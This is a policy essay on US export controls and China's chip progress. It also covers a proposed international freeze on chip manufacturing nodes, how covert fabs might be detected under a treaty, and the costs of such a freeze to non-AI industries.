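Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators depended on foreign parts until recently. A teardown of its leading chip of 2025, the 910C, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Chinese government later blacklisted the chip analysis firm TechInsights for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei's designs through a third party. The blacklisting may make such evidence harder to get.

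Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its chips are much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million.

Most of Huawei's chips don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of them use a slower kind of memory, similar to that in phones. Another 430,000 use stocks of Samsung HBM and memory smuggled in during 2025, and about 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000, or 16%, contain Chinese-made HBM. These figures come from a model of the supply chain, though the total matches a report in the *Wall Street Journal*.

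ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes nearly all of China's HBM. It had capacity for about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and analysts at SemiAnalysis expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The essay in *American Affairs* warns that forecasts often confuse wafer capacity with finished memory that a customer will accept. CXMT hasn't been able to buy American equipment since January 2025, and its HBM is about two generations behind the best. But the company is no longer short of money. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its revenue rose more than sevenfold in a year to $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. CXMT credits more capacity and a worldwide memory shortage that has raised prices.

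Huawei is also speeding up its plans. In 2025, it announced three generations of chips for the next three years, the Ascend 950, 960 and 970. In September 2026, it brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives the new date as the first quarter of 2027, with another version in the third. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now promises a new chip every year until 2029. But Huawei also admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), so an earlier launch may not mean many more chips.

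Little of Huawei's planned improvement comes from a better manufacturing process. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, for a fourfold gain by the 970 in late 2028, but SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20%. The rest has to come from larger dies and more dies in each package, as it did for Nvidia's Blackwell.

### Domestic tools and the EUV prototype

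Before 2022, Chinese fabs had little interest in Chinese equipment because they could buy better foreign tools. The controls forced them to try domestic ones. *Innovation under Pressure* predicts that by 2028 every new fab in China could get half its tools from domestic suppliers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants the country to be about 70% self-sufficient in chips by then, but according to the essay this is achievable only in some areas. SMIC appears to be testing a Chinese DUV machine, but probably for 28 nm chips, and it still relies on ASML's machines for its most advanced processes.

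Reports of a Chinese EUV machine deserve more caution. In December 2025, Reuters described a prototype that former ASML engineers had helped build. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and Reuters suggested that a machine fit for mass production would not be ready before 2030. The *American Affairs* essay says the team has very likely produced some EUV light, but that industry observers have seen no independent proof. A more optimistic rumour is that a prototype has existed for about two years and that SiCarrier, a toolmaker close to Huawei, is already building a full production line around it.

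A Chinese fab would need more than EUV light. It would also need nearly flawless masks, for example, and no Chinese company is known to make the best machines for writing patterns on them. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to matter until after 2030. That would be at least 11 years after the Dutch refusal, in line with the estimate in *If Anyone Builds It*.

Other leaks have even less evidence behind them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week In Review* relays a single report that a company in Hefei has built a desktop light source and that a customer has used it to make 14 nm chips. Even if that is true, chips of that class don't require EUV, since TSMC and Samsung made them without it.

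### How far behind is China?

The answer depends on the measure. The table compares SMIC with TSMC and Huawei with Nvidia. All the figures are Epoch AI's estimates except the density gap in years.

| Measure | Gap in 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | about 2×, or five years | ratio steady, lag in years growing |
| Peak speed of the best AI chip (4-bit) | 6.75×, or about four years | about 17.5× in 2027 |
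| Operations per dollar (4-bit) | 3.4× | level in 2022 |
| AI compute produced | about 25× | probably widening as foreign memory runs out |
| AI compute produced with Chinese HBM only | nearly 200× | about 100× in 2028 |

SMIC's lag in density is growing because DUV lithography is nearing its limits. SMIC's next process should match TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC would then be eight years behind, or less if a phone chip uses the process sooner. Huawei's lag in finished chips should stay at three to four years through 2030, because packaging makes up for some of the lag in density. Tom's Hardware puts the lag in data-centre chips at five to ten years, but Epoch AI's estimate of three to four is easier to check. It can be tested on the Ascend 970, which is due four years after Nvidia's B200 and should come close to it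 in speed.

The gap in performance per dollar matters most for a freeze, but it is the hardest to estimate because there is no reliable price for Huawei's best current chip, the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes $20,000, against $40,000 for an Nvidia B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much performance per dollar in 4-bit arithmetic, which equals about three to three and a half years of ordinary progress. But 4-bit arithmetic favors the B300. In 8-bit arithmetic the gap is only 2.25-fold, or two to two and a half years, and the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

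Huawei's expected revenue suggests that even this may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects to earn $12 billion from AI processors this year. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is only $8,000 each, or $13,600 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $12,000 per H100-equivalent for a B300 that costs $40,000. Either Huawei sells most of its chips for far less than Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, or it makes fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks.

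On paper, the controls may have raised the price of Chinese compute by a factor of about one to three, but they reduced the quantity far more. In 2022, Huawei's 910B matched the H100 on performance for the price, with a third of the performance at a third of the price, according to Epoch AI. Since then, China has been unable to make enough chips at any price. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

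Comparisons of chip specifications also leave out software, which affects how much of a chip's speed a developer can use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend hardware, so large training runs on Chinese chips are possible. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, even though they use domestic chips more and more. China's leading models are therefore poor evidence of what its own fabs can support.

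### Did the controls buy time or pay for a rival?

Supporters of the controls point to how few chips China can make. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. That is plausible for chips with Chinese HBM, but not for Huawei's total output, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100-equivalents. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 88 million. CFR makes a stronger case about the H200, warning that selling China three million of them in 2026 would provide more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If so, withholding them clearly limits China's computing power.

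*Innovation under Pressure* argues instead that the chokepoint strategy has failed. Without the controls, it argues, Chinese fabs would still be buying foreign tools, and Chinese toolmakers would have had few chances to test their products in a leading fab. An industry insider calls the result the "largest unforced technology transfer in history." The Chinese government has also added funding, including a $47 billion phase of its main chip fund and a new venture fund that may raise up to $144 billion.

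"Failed" is too strong a word for export controls that have left China without EUV and short of HBM, and the essay itself concedes that full independence is still quite distant. But it may be right about the long run. The two sides are mostly describing different periods. The evidence for the delay so far comes from teardowns and production estimates, while the case for a Chinese rival to ASML rests largely on forecasts and interviews. For a government that wants a lead of a few years in AI, the delay may well be worth it even if the controls prompt China to develop its own toolmakers. The controls look much worse for a government that wants to hold chips at a fixed node for decades, because those toolmakers would still be there in 2040.

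### What happens when the leader stops

Export controls never asked TSMC or Nvidia to slow down. SMIC has improved a good deal since 2022 and is still about as far behind as before, because its target kept moving. A node freeze would stop the target, or at least slow it. How long a follower needs to catch up is

ln *G* / (ln *a* − ln *b*)

years, where *G* is the size of the gap, *a* is the factor by which the follower improves each year and *b* is the factor for the leader. If both improve at the same rate, the follower never arrives.

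Suppose Huawei trails by a factor of 3.4 in performance per dollar and improves by 41% a year, as Nvidia has. Under a freeze, the leader's improvement might drop to between 14% and 28% a year, based on the estimates above of how much progress depends on the fab. Huawei would then catch up in 6 to 13 years. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether Huawei can sustain that rate, but even 13 years is much shorter than a halt of several decades.

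SMIC would find it difficult to close the last part of the gap with DUV machines. STEEL Team and colleagues think it might reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre with its next process and 164 million with the one after, if it moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Beyond that, they expect ordinary shrinking to become increasingly unattractive. TSMC's N2 has about 236 million on roughly the same measure. (TechInsights' figure of 313 million for N2 uses a different measure.) If the leading edge stopped at N2, SMIC could rise from about half of N2's density to 70% without EUV machines.

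Huawei hopes to go further by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its roadmap reaches 215 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area by 2030 and 295 million in 2031, which would be denser than a single layer of N2. But stacking, like adding a second die, uses more silicon and doesn't make each transistor much cheaper. A freeze would also let TSMC's customers stack N2 dies. AMD's MI450X, which puts an N2 die on top of a 3 nm one, already reaches 460 million.

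China would take longer to catch up in quantity. Epoch AI calculated that if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level while Chinese memory makers expanded very fast, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about a seventh of Nvidia's output. If Huawei then doubled its output every year, it would catch up around the end of 2033. But a node freeze wouldn't stop Nvidia from making more chips, so this calculation applies to a freeze combined with an output cap.

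### China would have to agree

The controls also differ from a freeze in their purpose. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the November rule for protecting "America's lead in the AI race" and called China the United States' foremost enemy, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A freeze would require China's agreement, but the controls were imposed without it, and China has every reason to evade them.

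The past seven years could therefore overstate or understate how fast China would advance after agreeing to a halt. China has treated catching up as a national emergency, and a government that had agreed to a halt might spend far less on it. But the same years show how quickly a country could advance if it left the agreement, and China would now start with trained engineers and its own tool companies. The six governments that control today's supply chain could not stop those companies by withholding parts, so Beijing would have to restrain them itself.

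A freeze at N2 would barely constrain China at first, because SMIC could advance for years before reaching the limit. Deciding whether China could buy EUV machines to get there would be harder. If the Dutch government kept blocking the sales, Beijing would see the treaty as a continuation of the export controls. If it allowed them, China could reach the leading edge much sooner, and the United States would lose the advantage that the controls were meant to protect. Beijing held up H200 chips that its own companies wanted and that Washington had agreed to sell, apparently to protect its domestic industry, which suggests it is unlikely to accept a treaty that keeps that industry dependent on ASML.

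## Would anyone build a secret fab, and could it stay secret?

If a treaty asked China and the United States to restrain their chip industries, each would wonder what the other was doing in secret. A covert fab could break the treaty in two ways. A *forbidden-process fab* would make chips on a more advanced process than the freeze allows. An *uncounted fab* would make permitted chips but leave them out of the records that inspectors use to track AI hardware.

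A node freeze alone gives nobody a reason to hide an N2 fab, because a government could openly build as many as it could pay for. The reason would come from other rules that would probably accompany a freeze, such as an output cap or the chip tracking in the MIRI draft.

### Who would gain?

At first, a secret fab using a forbidden process would offer so little that few governments would put a treaty at risk for it. A14 is only about 1.2 times as dense as N2, so a secret A14 fab would produce about as many transistors as a legal N2 fab that processed 20% more wafers.

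The temptation to build a secret fab would grow as the freeze went on. If the density that engineers could achieve kept rising by 16% a year, the best possible chip would be 4.4 times as dense as the best legal one after ten years, and 19 times as dense after twenty. But the companies that develop new processes today would have stopped, so a secret programme would have to develop its own. If it managed 8% a year, its chips would be 2.2 times as dense as the best legal ones after ten years and 4.7 times as dense after twenty. Even 8% may be too high. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2003 analysis of whether the US Defense Department could run its own advanced fab, which concluded that such a fab would keep up for only a generation or two if the best research moved to China along with manufacturing.

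Stricter limits make a secret fab more rewarding, because its value depends on how many chips everyone else has. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than half a percent of what Nvidia is making in 2026. If governments had dismantled the supply chain and collected the existing chips, as Krueger proposed in April, the same stock might be the largest AI cluster in the world.

A government that signed the treaty because it feared superintelligence might not want to build it in secret. But it could still fear that its rival was building it, or think that it could safely go slightly further than the treaty allowed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that some states would spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on getting around inspections.

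A company, by contrast, needs customers, and anyone who buys a chip can cut it open and find evidence that it was made on a forbidden process. The company would do better to run extra wafers through a fab that inspectors already know about. A 5 nm wafer costs about $17,000 and has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100. If 40 of them work, the finished accelerators are worth $1.2 million at the 2023 price. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit account for most of the difference, but an output cap would push the price up further. TSMC would be risking its entire legal business for a few hundred wafers, so a smaller foundry with less to lose would be more of a worry.

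Criminals have no use for a fab as long as they can get finished chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) describes a smuggler's $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. That is $50,000 per chip, close to the $48,000 cost of a $30,000 chip plus its share of a server and network. The processors in that order would have come from about 60 wafers, far too few to justify spending billions of dollars on a fab.

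### What a fab needs

Gwern collected figures on the size of fabs, mostly from 2007 to 2017. A fab for the newest nodes would generally be larger.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Capital | $10–12 billion for 7 nm, $14–18 billion for 5 nm (2017 estimates) |
| Clean room | 184,000 square feet at one Intel fab, 400,000 at another |
| Power | 55–65 megawatts at one fab |
| Ultrapure water | more than 40 miles of pipe |
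| Construction | 45,000 tons of steel and 10.5 million hours of work at Intel's Fab 42 |

When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned to spend $12 billion and employ 1,600 people to process 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm. A fab with a hundredth of that capacity would cost much more than $120 million, because it would still need at least one of nearly every machine and engineers to run them.

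Anyone building a secret fab may find experienced staff harder to get than money. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They suggest that governments track where these people work, because a country would find it very difficult to build an advanced chip industry without them.

A small fab would need few lithography machines. ASML's current EUV model can process 230 wafers an hour. If it ran half the time and each chip needed 20 EUV layers, one machine could support about 4,000 wafers a month. With 40 working H100-size dies per wafer, that is nearly two million H100-equivalents a year. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of all of the roughly 340 machines, although anyone who obtained one secretly would also have to keep it running without ASML.

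### How small could it be?

A fab using SMIC's methods would need no EUV machine. If each wafer yields 30 good dies, each with about a third of an H100's performance, one wafer provides 10 H100-equivalents. The table shows what a year's output could do, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. It uses the lowest and highest limits on a training run that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found in existing proposals.

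| Wafers per month | H100-equivalents after a year | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 24 days | 66 years |
| 100 | 12,000 | 2.4 days | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 120,000 | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 1.2 million | 35 minutes | 24 days |

If 10^24 FLOP is dangerous, even a fab closer in size to a laboratory than a factory could matter. Imec, a research centre in Belgium, already runs a pilot line of this kind, where it develops advanced processes with help from the industry's toolmakers. So inspectors would have to visit research lines as well as commercial fabs.

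In the first years of a treaty, though, a small covert fab would matter less than chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. A fab making 100 wafers a month would take more than 80 years to produce a million H100-equivalents.

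A covert fab would become more important as those chips wore out. If chips last five years, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 20,000 replacements a year. Making them would take about 170 wafers a month, less than 1% of what TSMC planned for Arizona. A few hundred wafers a month is therefore a reasonable estimate of the smallest fab that could matter during a halt of several decades.

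These figures cover only the processor. An accelerator also needs memory and packaging, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has held back Huawei, even though it operates openly and with its government's support. A secret project would have to make these parts too, or divert them from legal factories.

### Would anyone notice?

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, think fabs for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. As the computation needed for a dangerous system falls, smaller and simpler fabs would be enough, and building one in secret would become feasible. Even then, they expect inspectors to find such a fab more easily than a data centre able to do the same training.

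They don't estimate the size of such a fab, but the comparison is sound. A data centre can shrink almost without limit. At 10,000 H100-equivalents it draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment usually makes it identifiable in satellite images. At 1,000 it looks much like a hospital or a hotel from above, and at 100 it fits into a 12-metre container. A fab has a minimum size, because even one that makes ten wafers a month needs a clean room, ultrapure water and a full set of machines. Anyone with a covert fab would also have to hide the data centre that used its chips.

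The claim that covert fabs are infeasible is less convincing for uncounted fabs. SMIC's 7 nm process is several generations behind the frontier, but a fab at that level could still make enough chips to exceed the MIRI draft's limit. China already has engineers who know the process.

Time would favour the inspectors. A training run might last a few weeks, whereas a fab takes years to build and is worth building only if it then runs for years. If the chance of discovering it in any one year is *p*, the chance of discovering it within *n* years is

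1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a fab that takes three years to build and runs for five, a 20% yearly chance of detection gives an 83% chance overall, but a 5% yearly chance gives only 34%. Both results are somewhat too high, because the formula treats each year as independent. A fab that has stayed hidden for five years is probably hidden well enough to go undetected for a sixth.

### Black markets and bombs

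Gwern looked for precedents in other illegally made goods. Drug laboratories produce many tons a year, but they are small and use chemistry that is often a century old. Even so, the larger ones tend to be in areas that governments don't control. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas, but it finished only one prototype when it tried to manufacture a thousand assault rifles of a simple design. Counterfeit electronics are the closest comparison, and they mostly come from legitimate factories that run extra shifts. This suggests that a declared fab with a dishonest owner is a more likely source of uncounted chips than a hidden fab.

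The nuclear precedent seems encouraging at first, since Gwern counted only eight nuclear powers in 2012. Newcomers also built relatively crude weapons, because advanced designs depend on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down. Gwern concludes that governments can suppress the most advanced technologies much more easily than older, simpler ones.

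Forbidden-process fabs would be hard to build because they would need knowledge that nobody has yet. Uncounted fabs would get easier to build during a freeze, because today's frontier would become an old technology and each year more people would have the tacit knowledge to reproduce it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well nuclear inspections worked. Early inspections focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite being inspected. Governments then strengthened the system and made it easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites, often after a tip from an intelligence agency. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version. Even under the weaker system, every secret programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

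But chips are harder to find than nuclear material, which gives off radiation. A network of 300 stations monitors for nuclear tests, and nothing comparable could detect a training run. Scher and Thiergart note that a lost or stolen AI chip looks much like any other computer part. So inspectors would have to catch a covert project while it was still building its fab or buying machines.

### What inspectors could check

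Baker considers three ways a country could make chips in secret. It could underreport what its declared fabs produce, use undeclared machines, or build an undeclared fab.

For declared fabs, Scher and Thiergart propose resident inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. The inspectors would check that a fab had the capacity its owner claimed and was making only what the agreement allowed. This would be a small job by nuclear standards. Fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced AI chips, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear sites. The IAEA also runs over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Scher and colleagues.

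But small errors in the count would matter. If the records for SMIC's 70,000 advanced wafers a month were wrong by 1%, the missing 700 wafers a month would provide 84,000 H100-equivalents a year, several times the output of the small covert fab described above. Fabs also routinely scrap wafers, so inspectors would have to confirm that wafers recorded as scrap had really been scrapped.

The MIRI draft cites as a precedent a 1987 missile treaty that let inspectors stand at a factory gate and examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Wafers are much smaller than missiles. A standard carrier holds 25, enough for about a thousand H100s, so checks at the gate would achieve little without checks inside. Because the draft calls for tracking chips until they are installed, inspectors would also have several later chances to notice that the chip counts don't match.

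MIRI's researchers disagree slightly about how ready these methods are. Scher and Thiergart rated fab inspections as highly feasible within a year, assuming political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. A year later, Barnett and colleagues rated them only "medium" and gave their highest rating to spotting new fabs under construction.

Enforcing the freeze itself would mean inspecting the manufacturing process as well as counting wafers. To confirm that TSMC had not moved beyond N2, foreign inspectors would need to see much of how N2 works. If some of them came from China, SMIC could learn what export controls are meant to keep from it. Governments could limit this risk by having inspectors measure sample wafers instead of reading TSMC's recipes. Baker found that worries about commercial secrets also shaped nuclear inspections, but governments still agreed on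 them.

Finding undeclared fabs is mainly a job for intelligence agencies, which can look for construction, track money and specialised machines, and talk to whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think that secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect it. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, which they describe as quick estimates.

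### The fabs linked to Huawei

The best-known case of alleged secret fabs involves Huawei. In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned that Huawei was assembling a network of fabs under other companies' names. In 2025, the *Financial Times* published satellite images of three new plants in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei.

The alleged network has since grown. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (Amir, 2026) relays claims that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 fabs through state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies. The newest claim, reported in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026), is that Huawei is working with the Chinese government and the memory maker SwaySure to build a DRAM plant in Shenzhen.

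If these reports are right, Huawei hid who controlled the fabs, but not the fabs themselves. Journalists and analysts learned which city the plants were in, who the partners were and roughly what they would make, all without any right to inspect them. This suggests a large covert fab would not stay secret for long. But nobody had required Huawei to declare its fabs, so it had less reason to hide them than a treaty violator would. The case also can't show whether other fabs have gone unnoticed.

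Satellite images of a fab don't reveal which manufacturing process it uses. They have similar limits for data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used them to estimate that the site could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers, but relied on Huawei's own documents to identify the type of servers. Analysts identified SMIC's newest process by cutting open a chip from a phone that was on public sale, but a secret programme wouldn't sell its chips.

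Regulators can misclassify even a well-known fab. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automatic track that carries wafers between them. They operate as a single factory, but American rules treat them as separate and sanction only one. A treaty would have to count buildings as one fab if wafers move between them.

Foundries that operate openly have been a source of restricted chips too. The Institute for Progress (IFP) counts TSMC's work for Huawei among the failures of the export controls. The locations of TSMC's fabs were well known, but the authorities missed that the customer was Huawei.

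Cases over chipmaking tools are similar. In 2024, American prosecutors announced charges against two Chinese nationals over an alleged plan, dating from 2015 to 2018, to export a wafer-cutting machine to a blacklisted company in Chengdu. In February 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle allegations that it had shipped equipment to SMIC without the required licences. In both cases the authorities acted years after the events. Enforcement of a freeze could be just as slow, and a fab can make many wafers before a tool case reaches court. These cases also include only the people investigators caught. Epoch AI's evidence on smuggled chips has the same limitation, because it comes mainly from indictments and news reports.

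No EUV machine is publicly known to have gone missing, and one would be much harder to lose than a wafer cutter. The parties to a treaty could track every EUV machine. A covert fab that used older DUV machines would be harder to rule out, because fabs all over the world rely on them to make ordinary chips.

### Could AI help a late builder?

AI tools can already do much of the work of designing a chip, which is largely writing and testing code. A covert project would need fewer engineers as a result, but design is rarely the main obstacle. Huawei, for example, can design far more chips than Chinese fabs can make. Better designs would still help by getting more performance out of an old process.

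Process engineering is the more important case. In 2023, engineers at Lam Research, an American toolmaker, published an experiment in which people and algorithms competed to develop a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole. They worked on a simulated machine, and each test added to their total cost. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms usually did worse on their own because they wasted tests at the start, when human experience helped most. When an expert began the work and an algorithm finished it, the cost fell by about half.

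Today's AI systems are far more capable than those algorithms and would probably save more. They could also supply some of the knowledge that a newcomer lacks, though the tacit part is by definition missing from the documents they learned from. AI can help a team choose better tests, but each real test still needs a machine, a wafer and a measurement. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced fab, and AI can't shorten that by much, so a team that must see the finished result before trying its next idea gets about 20 attempts in five years.

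The greatest danger is that AI could find another way to make chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking EUV machines and other critical parts could prevent covert production for years, but they warn that other methods might become viable, particularly with help from highly capable AI. AI could also speed up work on EUV through ordinary engineering help. If it halved the decade or so that a rival would need to copy the EUV supply chain, a halt that began in 2027 could lose its best chokepoint in the early 2030s instead of around 2040.

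Inspectors could also use AI, for example to search satellite images and shipping records. A halt would leave both sides with roughly the AI systems that existed when it began, so the longer governments wait to start one, the more help a covert builder will have from AI.

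## What would a freeze cost industries other than AI?

A freeze that every fab obeyed would also stop progress in chips for uses other than AI, which still make up most of the market. Tung reports that AI processors, together with their memory and networking chips, accounted for nearly a third of the $793 billion the world spent on semiconductors in 2025. The rest went to chips for phones, cars, factory machines and many other products, and a freeze would hurt some of these industries far more than others.

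### Who needs the newest chips?

The research firm Gartner, whose figures Tung uses, sorts chip sales by the product the chips end up in. The last row of the table is the remainder after the three largest uses, and the last column is a rough guide to each use's demand for leading-edge chips.

| Use | Chip sales in 2025 | Share | What needs the leading edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $324 billion | 40.8% | AI accelerators, processors for servers and PCs |
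| Communications | $211 billion | 26.6% | Phone processors |
| Cars | $87 billion | 11.0% | Computers for driver assistance |
| Consumer electronics, industry, defence, data storage | $171 billion | 21.6% | Game consoles and a few specialised systems |

AI probably already accounts for most of the computing row. Phones are the biggest consumer product at the leading edge. The best phone processors of late 2025, from Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, all use the third version of TSMC's 3 nm process.

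A freeze would barely affect many other chips, because they gain little from a new node. Analogue chips, sensors, optical parts and single-function components such as power switches brought in $181 billion in 2025, or 23% of all semiconductor sales. A power switch has to carry a large current and a camera sensor has to catch light, so there is often no point in shrinking them. Manufacturers make most of these products on mature nodes.

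Carmakers would lose little for a long time. Tung expects the chips in an average vehicle to be worth $1,902 in 2034, up from $860 in 2024, because of electric motors and driver assistance. Most of that growth doesn't depend on the next node. A carmaker that buys 28 nm chips today could keep moving to denser processes for years after a freeze, since TSMC took about fourteen years to get from 28 nm to 2 nm. A freeze would also have little effect for a long time on most industrial and military equipment, which often stays in service for decades with the chips it was designed around.

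A freeze could eventually make chips more expensive for carmakers and appliance makers. Their chips are cheap partly because phone and AI companies pay for each new fab and then move to a newer one, leaving behind a factory that has already earned back its cost. If nobody could move beyond 2 nm, phone and AI companies would keep using the 2 nm fabs, and other buyers would have to compete with them for capacity or pay for new fabs.

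In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern worries most about low-power embedded processors and buyers in poor countries, because a freeze would set a floor under the price of processing power. He may be too pessimistic about the near future, because the chips in cheap phones and embedded devices are usually made several nodes behind the leading edge. They could keep improving until they reached 2 nm, when the price floor would start to hurt.

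Phone makers, PC makers, cloud companies and scientists who run large simulations would lose first. They might lose a larger share of their progress than AI developers would. In Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains, shorter numbers and complex matrix instructions account for about 70% of the improvement since 2012. Those changes suit neural networks but do little for a database or a web browser, so the makers of ordinary processors depend more on manufacturing progress.

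### What happened when processors stopped getting faster

Something like a partial freeze has already happened once. In 2002 Intel told software developers that its processors, which had just run at 4 GHz (four billion steps per second) in a demonstration, would reach 10 GHz. The chips overheated, and in October 2004 Intel gave up on faster versions of its Pentium 4. In 2005 it began selling chips with two processors, or cores. Transistor counts kept rising, but a program could use the extra core only if its programmers had split the work into parts that could run simultaneously.

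The economist Thompson, in *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, a preliminary draft, used this surprise to estimate what faster computers are worth to a business. He reasoned that companies whose software happened to be parallel would keep benefiting from new chips, while others would fall behind. He took data on the software at 6,600 Swedish business sites between 2001 and 2007, and asked computer scientists how parallel each type of software was. He then compared the scores with each firm's total factor productivity, which measures how much a firm sells for what it puts in:

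productivity = sales / (*L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *M*^*c*)

Here *L*, *K* and *M* are labour, capital and materials, and the exponents are their shares of the firm's costs.

Before the switch, parallel software made no measurable difference to firms' productivity. Between 2005 and 2007, firms whose software was one standard deviation more parallel raised their productivity by an extra 0.75 percentage points a year, or 0.62 when Thompson used rankings instead of scores. Over the whole period, the third of firms with the most parallel software gained 2.5 percentage points more than the third with the least, all of it after 2005. He ran the same test on 2002, when there should have been no effect, and found none.

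These are large effects for a change in one component, and the data behind them are limited. About 300 computer scientists received the survey, and roughly a fifth replied. The scores give equal weight to a program a firm uses all day and one it hardly opens, and only about 35% of the sample had accounts complete enough for the full analysis. MIT's summary of a later version, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), describes the same result without numbers.

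The study also measures a gap between firms, whereas a freeze would hold back all of them. Thompson considers his estimate a lower bound on the value of Moore's law, because even the firms that fell behind got some benefit from the new chips, such as more memory on the processor. But his data end before most firms had time to adapt. The film studio DreamWorks rewrote much of its animation software in 2008 and made it 70% faster. Someone at Intel told Thompson that few companies had done such work earlier, because they could wait a few years for faster chips instead. Under a freeze they could no longer do that, and better software would make up for some of the lost progress.

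How much of the lost speed industries could recover by rewriting software varies by task. When the makers of the statistics program Stata rewrote it for multicore chips, one common calculation ran 6.5 times as fast on eight cores, but another ran only 1.2 times as fast because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Weather, proteins and oil

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides the best evidence for particular industries. It compares how much computing power several fields used over the years with the results they got. In each field, performance improved by a roughly fixed amount every time computing power grew tenfold.

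| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts falls by 0.33 °F | 22 |
| Protein folding | Accuracy rises by 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP only) | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 33 |

Weather forecasting is the most convincing case. The average error in the American weather agency's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, and in a regression, computing power accounts for 94% of the variation. But the agency's computing power grew so steadily that the regression can't separate its effect from that of anything else that improved year after year, such as satellites. Thompson and colleagues answer that forecasters test the effect directly, by letting a model run for longer than it normally could and checking whether the forecast improves. Such tests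 are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't confirm the 94% figure.

If the figure is right and a weather agency's budget stays constant, a freeze would after ten years add an estimated 0.1 to 0.3 °F to its forecast errors, which few people would notice. This assumes the earlier estimates for AI chips, in which the price of compute falls by a factor of 31 in ten years without a freeze and by a factor of 4 to 12 with one. The agency would then have 2.6 to 8 times less computing power than it would have had without the freeze.

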